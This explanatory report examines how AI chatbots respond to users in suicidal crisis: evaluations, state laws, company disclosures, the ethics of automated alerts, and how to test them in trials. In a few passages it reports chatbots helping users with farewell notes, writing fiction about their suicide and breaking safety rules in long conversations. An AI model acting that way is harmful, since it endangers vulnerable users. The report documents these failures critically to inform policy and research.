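Newer models are much less likely to encourage suicide. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users towards other people more often than older models did. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the companies' consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions they sell to developers.

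The remaining failures often began with a request for help with a task. Recent models still wrote fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and they occasionally helped with a farewell note, though such a request may be the clearest warning a chatbot gets. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios. Reiley wrote in the New York Times that her daughter had asked ChatGPT to improve the note she left her parents.

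Long conversations are another weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give an answer that broke the company's rules after many more messages. In Rein and colleagues' study, models also scored lower in conversations with several messages than in single exchanges, though the longer conversations may have been harder. Nearly all of these longer conversations had only three user messages, so they were much shorter than Rottenberg's.

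All these tests grade what a chatbot writes. None shows whether the user called the crisis line or was safer the next day.

### What the laws require

California and New York both require a crisis protocol (Moen, 2026, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*). New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

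California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol that includes crisis referrals, and operators must publish its details. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what procedures they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that also require crisis protocols and take effect in January 2027.

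California's law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI easily fits that description. Companies could dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT does, although Rottenberg used it that way.

Neither the California nor the New York law requires companies to tell a parent or the police, or to find out what happened to the user, so a company can comply by showing a crisis line number. A California operator could report how many referrals it made without knowing how many people followed one, how many were never in danger, or how many people in danger its software missed. The total would also rise if the company showed the crisis line number to more people who didn't need it.

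A chatbot's crisis protocol can fail in use. Moen, whose company sells a wellbeing app, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Under a law that requires companies to report how many referrals they make, the ten failures would only slightly lower the total reported by the chatbot's company.

### What the companies have published

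When OpenAI announced Trusted Contact, it gave no accuracy target and no plan to report results. It acknowledged only that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. When NPR asked how many people had signed up, the company said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It doesn't seem to have said how many alerts its staff have sent to chosen contacts, how often those contacts found a real emergency, or whether anyone came to harm afterwards.

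OpenAI has been more open about ChatGPT's replies than about its alerts. In September 2026 it released a test of responses to mental health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, and Transluce published a dataset on this use. Outsiders can now compare chatbots' replies fairly well, but they have no similar information about alerts.

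Anthropic, Google and Character.AI have no known system for alerting anyone outside the chat, so the relevant figures are how often they show a crisis line, how many users contact it, and how many people in danger never see it. None of the three appears to have published these figures. Meta hasn't said how often its planned alerts to parents would be wrong.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Constantin describes it as a report on preventing violence, so it may not cover alerts about suicide.

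## What evidence should a developer have before automating interventions?

People disagree about what developers should do while the effects of chatbot alerts remain unknown. Some want developers to act on the warnings they already have. Others want trials first, as with a drug or medical device, and some oppose any escalation without the user's consent.

### Acting now because waiting costs lives

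Toomey defended Facebook's detection system against Marks in *Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*. A law professor who once worked for Cornell University's police, he argued that finding someone who is about to attempt suicide is emergency work, not medicine. Many people in danger never see a therapist, or hide their thoughts from one. Police rely on calls from friends, roommates and strangers, who miss many people and raise many false alarms. Software would only have to do somewhat better than those callers to be an improvement. Toomey also opposed asking users to opt in, because those who declined would probably be more likely to be suicidal.

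Facebook gave a similar reason for using software. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, said in CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* that experts agree people need help as fast as possible.

Some bereaved families also want companies to do more with what their software detects. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they want ChatGPT to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors and end conversations about suicide methods. Ending a conversation could itself leave a user feeling abandoned, so this measure needs testing too.

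In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Laura Reiley told her interviewer, Hepburn, that a human therapist who heard a plan like her daughter's would have had to act. She hopes chatbots will respond differently when someone describes a clear plan, perhaps by bringing in outside help. But she thinks many people confide in chatbots because chatbots can't "rat them out", and she doesn't know how to resolve that conflict.

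Reiley and her husband had one warning. About seven weeks before she died, Sophie Rottenberg called them and said she had considered taking her own life. They drove to another state to fetch her, but she convinced them that the danger had passed. An alert about what she was telling ChatGPT might have shown them that she was still in danger. But she might have convinced them again that she was safe, so a developer needs to know what happens in the weeks after an alert as well as on the first night.

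The main objection to acting now is that a well-meant intervention can do harm. The online skills course in Simon's trial appeared to increase self-harm, and a company with no comparison group would have missed it. Toomey replies that calls from bystanders already cause the same kinds of mistakes. That is true, but friends and neighbours will keep calling the police after the software is introduced, so its alerts would mostly add to their calls. The extra visits therefore have to be worthwhile in themselves.

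### Testing first, as with a drug or device

Marks wanted technology companies to adopt some of the rules that medical researchers follow. An independent ethics board would approve their research, and an independent committee would keep checking whether each programme was safe and effective. Users would be able to opt out and delete predictions about themselves. According to *Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*, he also suggested that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, could treat suicide prediction tools as medical devices.

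In *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, Barnett and Torous described a dilemma between evidence-based care and innovative research. They thought Facebook's programme should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and users' informed consent. New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* reports that they also thought public health departments were better suited to the work than a company that answers to shareholders.

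At a November 2025 meeting on AI therapy, the FDA's outside advisers wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials, count missed cases and adverse events, and keep collecting data after release (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). They were mainly discussing a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and the chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). Their advice therefore applies to ChatGPT's alerts only by analogy.

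The best objection to testing first is that people may die while a company waits for results. Suppose a response prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 alerts and a company would send 50,000 alerts a year. Each year of delay would then mean 100 deaths that the response could have prevented. If the response instead causes a net 1 death per 1,000 alerts, launching it would lead to 50 more deaths a year. Without a test, the company can't tell whether the response would prevent deaths or cause them.

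A company can test an automated intervention without delaying its launch by introducing it for a random half of eligible users on the day it would otherwise have launched it for everyone. If the company has too few staff to help everyone at first, choosing people by lottery doesn't reduce the number who get help.

### Never escalating without consent

Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers* argues that intervening without consent increases suicidality, causes trauma and reduces trust in crisis lines, and that transgender people, people of colour, undocumented people and minors bear more of the harm. It also objects that most callers are never clearly told that a crisis line may send someone.

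Research supports part of this argument. Patients who felt coerced into going to hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, and the Allegheny study found that hospitalization raised the risk of death in cases where doctors could disagree about whether to hospitalize. Neither finding shows that intervening without consent increases suicidality in general, and the Allegheny estimate doesn't apply to the clearest emergencies.

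A ban on overriding a person's refusal of help is hardest to defend when a suicide attempt has already begun. The person may be unconscious or confused, and could die before they can change their mind. Supporters can reply that the ban may save other people, who would talk openly only to a service that never calls the police, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Asking for consent in advance avoids some of this conflict. Users of OpenAI's Trusted Contact choose before a crisis who may be told, and Holly Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users when they are not in an emergency. A company could also ask users in advance whether they would want an ambulance if they said they had begun an attempt. The company would still have to decide what to do about users who said no, but it would know how many there were.

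People on both sides of the debate over alerts often want the results measured. Toomey and Marks both want data on actual suicides. Adam Raine's parents want an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*.

### Comparing lives saved with lives lost

A developer can put the main benefits and harms of sending emergency services into one calculation:

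Deaths averted per 1,000 dispatches = 1,000 × (risk of death without help × proportion prevented − risk of death caused) − deaths from deterred disclosure

The last term counts deaths, per 1,000 dispatches, among people who stay silent because they fear being reported.

Suppose 10% of dispatches end in a judgement-call hospitalization, and each of those raises the risk of death by 1 percentage point, as the Allegheny study estimated. That would cause 1 extra death per 1,000 dispatches (10% × 1% = 0.1%), so the dispatches would have to prevent more than 1 death per 1,000 to save lives on balance.

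How hard that is depends on how much danger people were in. The table leaves out deterrence. Its last column uses the Allegheny study's confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

| Risk of death without help | A group with roughly this risk | Share of deaths that dispatches must prevent | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, over a week, at best | 100% | 20% to more than 100% |
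| 0.5% | People leaving psychiatric hospital, over a year | 20% | 4% to 36% |
| 2% | People treated in hospital for self-harm, over a year | 5% | 1% to 9% |
| 5% | People in the middle of an attempt | 2% | 0.4% to 3.6% |

The groups cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Still, sending help during an attempt would probably pass this test even if it worked only occasionally, while sending police because of a worrying message could fail even if the visits prevented most of the deaths.

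In the United States, fatal police shootings might add another 0.01 to 0.1 deaths per 1,000 visits. Deterring people from disclosing could add more deaths. In the earlier invented example, a 1% fall in disclosure caused 0.5 deaths per 1,000 alerts.

Suppose the people reached have a 2% risk of death and the dispatches prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 2 per 1,000. Subtracting 1 death for hospitalization and 0.5 for deterrence leaves 0.5 per 1,000, or one life saved for every 2,000 dispatches. Those dispatches would also lead to about 200 judgement-call hospitalizations, and some people would lose their jobs as a result. The formula includes only deaths, so a developer has to weigh the other harms separately.

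The same calculation can be used to estimate the harm of doing nothing. If 1,000 users a year were in the middle of an attempt, about 50 would die without help. If dispatches would prevent a fifth of those deaths, a company that never sent anyone would fail to save about ten people a year, before subtracting any harm the dispatches would cause.

### Matching the evidence to the response

A developer should have more evidence before automating responses that can do more harm. Each step in the table adds to the ones above it. The lines between steps are a judgement, and reasonable people could draw them elsewhere.

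| Evidence | What the developer learns | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each language and group | Who gets flagged, and who gets missed | Showing a helpline number or offering a counsellor |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether the decision depends on who reads the case | Alerting a contact the user has chosen |
| An audit of responders in each place | Who would come, and what they might do | Sending help when an attempt seems to have begun |
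| A pilot with follow-up | What happens to people over the next few months | Limited use of alerts that users can't refuse |
| A randomized or staggered rollout | Whether people do better than they would have otherwise | Routine use of those alerts |
| Monitoring with stopping rules | Whether the response is still safe | Continuing any of these responses |

The skills course is a reason to test mild responses in trials too, once they reach millions of people. But a company can show people a helpline number during the trial.

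**Accuracy.** In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson knows of no highly accurate suicide-detection method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Several US states nevertheless require chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods" of detection. Hanson describes a test in which a chatbot mistook a user's vague thoughts about death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

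Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. Saltz and Leibowicz report that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, but their primer relies mainly on English-language research and American companies. Within a country, errors may also affect some groups more than others. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige, a lead author of RAND's school monitoring study, warned that monitoring software might single out students of colour. She also described LGBTQ students who were outed after the software flagged their searches.

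To estimate the share of correct flags to within 5 percentage points, a company would need clinicians to assess about 385 flagged cases for each language and group. Finding the people its software missed would take much more work. If 1 unflagged user in 2,000 were in danger, clinicians who read 20,000 randomly chosen users' conversations would find only about ten. They should find more if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

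A company can have two reviewers judge the same cases independently. When they disagree, the case is a judgement call, and the company could offer a counsellor instead of sending police. If it assigns cases to reviewers at random, it can also use the Allegheny method to compare reviewers who escalate often with those who rarely do, without changing who gets help.

**Responders.** Toomey knew of no wellness check at Cornell that escalated dangerously. Marks describes a fatal police response in Overland Park, Kansas, in January 2018, after a 911 caller said John Albers, a high school student, had threatened suicide during a video chat. As a minivan came out of the family's garage, an officer fired 13 shots into it and killed Albers. Police said the vehicle had moved towards the officer, but Albers's mother said in a lawsuit that he was simply backing out.

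Before sending alerts to an area, a company should find out who answers them at night, whether the local crisis team accepts third-party calls, and how often visits end in the use of force or hospitalization. It should also check whether attempting suicide is a crime there, because an alert to the police could then lead to prosecution. In 2019 Marks listed Singapore and Malaysia among the countries with such laws, though both have since repealed them.

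Next, a company could pilot the response with perhaps 1,000 consenting users and contact them a week, a month and three months after an alert. It should ask whether help came, whether anyone hurt them and whether they would tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts again. It should also follow up with users whose cases reviewers decided not to escalate, since some of them will have been in danger.

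A pilot of this size can reveal common problems, such as contacts who never see the message, but it can't show that a response is safe. Even if the response caused no deaths among 1,000 people, the true risk of death from it could be as high as about 3 per 1,000, which is three times the harm from hospitalization in the worked example.

### How many people a trial needs

To detect a fall in deaths, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

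n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk of death without the response and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the response had no effect, 5% of trials would still show an apparent effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

For a fall in the yearly suicide rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.00896 ÷ 0.000001, or about 70,000 people per group. Researchers would expect about 350 deaths in one group and 280 in the other.

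The table shows how many people it takes to detect a fall of one-fifth in other outcomes.

| Outcome | Without the response | With the response | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, low-risk group | 0.1% | 0.08% | about 350,000 |
| Suicide, medium-risk group | 0.5% | 0.4% | about 70,000 |
| Suicide, high-risk group | 2% | 1.6% | about 17,000 |
| Suicide attempt | 4% | 3.2% | about 8,500 |

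Suicide attempts are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. When planning the trial described in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) assumed that about 4% of patients would attempt suicide over 18 months. But, as with REACH VET, fewer attempts would not prove that a response saved lives.

A real trial would probably need more people than the table suggests. If only half of the people assigned to a response received it, the average effect would be half as large, and detecting it in the 0.5% group would take almost 300,000 people per trial arm. Detecting a harm of 1 extra death per 1,000 in the 0.5% group would take about 86,000 people per arm.

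The developer of a large chatbot could quickly find two groups of 70,000 people for a trial. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the two groups would be about 8% of one week's total. But a trial that sent police to 70,000 Americans would be hard to justify, because officers might kill up to seven of them at the risks estimated earlier. A trial would be easier to justify if it tested a phone call from a counsellor, or compared police with a mobile crisis team for people who would get a visit anyway.

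### Finding out what happened to users

Linking users to their outcomes is harder than recruiting them. A company may know only a user's email address, and someone who stops logging in may have died, recovered or changed apps. Simon and colleagues avoided this problem by enrolling members of health plans, whose records they could match with death certificates and insurance claims.

A company could invite users to join a research register while they are well. Members would give their name and date of birth and agree to confidential searches of death and hospital records. If the software later flagged a member, the company would randomly assign them to a response. It would send their identity and assigned response, but not their conversations, to an independent body such as a university. That body would search the records and report only totals, so the company would not learn which members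 had died or gone to hospital.

If the software flagged 2% of members in a year, the register would need 7 million members to provide 140,000 people for a trial. Members would probably also trust the company more than other users do, so the results might not apply to the people who most fear being reported.

Privacy law adds difficulty. Hanson notes that laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict what companies can do with health information they infer from people's behaviour, which could include a suicide flag. If people can withdraw consent, as privacy laws increasingly allow, the people most at risk may be missing from the data. Hanson wants lawmakers to clarify how companies can protect users' safety without breaking privacy law.

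Comparing whole regions avoids identifying anyone. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a staggered rollout in the province of Noord-Brabant, with suicide deaths as the main outcome. The province had 365 suicides in 2017, and the researchers calculated that the study needed at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20% fall.

Alerts would have a much smaller effect on a region's suicide rate, because many people who die by suicide never confide in a chatbot. If flagged users accounted for a tenth of suicides and alerts prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by 2%. Detecting that would take about 78,000 suicides across the two groups, or more than a year and a half of all American suicides. But regional figures would include people who stopped confiding in the chatbot because of alerts, and a trial of flagged users would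 miss them.

### Randomizing without withholding help

Randomizing is easiest to defend when experts don't know whether a response helps and everyone still gets the help they would have had anyway, as in Simon's trial. A developer could give every flagged user a supportive reply and a crisis line number, and randomly choose who also gets a call from a counsellor.

Some people in a trial should get urgent help whichever group they are in. *A blended face-to-face and smartphone intervention for suicide prevention* is the plan for a trial among construction workers in which anyone the researchers found to be at risk would get case management and helpline details. A chatbot trial could likewise exclude anyone who seemed to be in the middle of a suicide attempt and send them help immediately.

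A company that can't introduce a response everywhere at once can randomize the order in which places get it. Researchers can also randomize whole communities. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* describes a trial that randomized villages in rural Gujarat, India, and aimed to reduce suicides and attempts by 20%.

Making individuals wait for an intervention is less useful. In the trial planned in *The effectiveness of a suicide prevention app for indigenous Australian youths*, the comparison group would get the app after six weeks, which is too soon to measure a change in deaths. The study was for people without active suicidal intent, for whom a short wait is less dangerous. The FDA's advisers also doubted that waiting lists were ideal for testing AI therapy.

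Consent is harder to arrange. Simon and colleagues asked for consent only from patients they offered a programme, sent up to three rounds of invitations, and stopped contacting anyone who declined. This approach is reasonable for an offer that people can ignore, but a poor model for involuntary dispatch, which they can't decline. A company should ask users in advance for consent to involuntary dispatch, and an independent ethics board should decide whether any exception is justified.

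Companies may not have to consult such a board. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford University, told CBS News that most technology companies fall outside the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people in research. Outside review would be voluntary for them unless lawmakers required it.

### When to stop, and what to publish

Before a trial begins, the company and an independent committee should agree on what would make them stop it. Suppose the committee first checks the results when each group has 17,500 people and a year of follow-up. At a yearly risk of death of 0.5%, about 88 people would be expected to die in each group. A difference of at least 27 deaths would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the company and committee could agree to stop the trial if the group assigned to alerts had at least 27 more deaths than the other group.

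That is too many deaths to wait for, and a smaller harm would go unnoticed. The committee should also watch for earlier signs of harm, such as more attempts, injuries caused by responders or a fall in disclosure. It could require less evidence to stop for harm than to conclude that the response works. It should also decide in advance how much evidence of benefit would justify offering the response to everyone, because withholding an effective response also leads to deaths.

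Monitoring has to continue after the trial. An update to the chatbot or its detection software could change who gets flagged, so the company should repeat its accuracy tests with each new version. The available responders can also change, as they did when Eugene's civilian crisis service closed.

Little of this information is public. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported in August that no one had systematically monitored or researched harms from chatbots. A report for Virginia's legislature, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), found no independent, verifiable safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots. It also concluded that voluntary commitments by social media companies had done little to address harm.

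Companies that publish results can choose flattering measures. Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in a year, according to *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021). The company based that number on reports from school districts and on flagged content containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, so a pupil could count as a life saved because of what they had written, even if nobody knew what happened next.

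A more useful public report would include:

- how many people the software flagged and how many cases reviewers escalated, by country and language
- how often responders found an emergency, used force or took someone to hospital against their will
- known deaths and attempts after an alert, and among flagged users for whom the company sent no alert
- how many users disclosed suicidal thoughts before and after alerts began.

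Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal concerns and competition discourage AI companies from sharing information about their suicide prevention work. The first company to publish figures on its harms might face lawsuits and bad publicity, and a competitor that hadn't measured its own harms would look safer. Requiring every company to publish the same figures would reduce that disadvantage.
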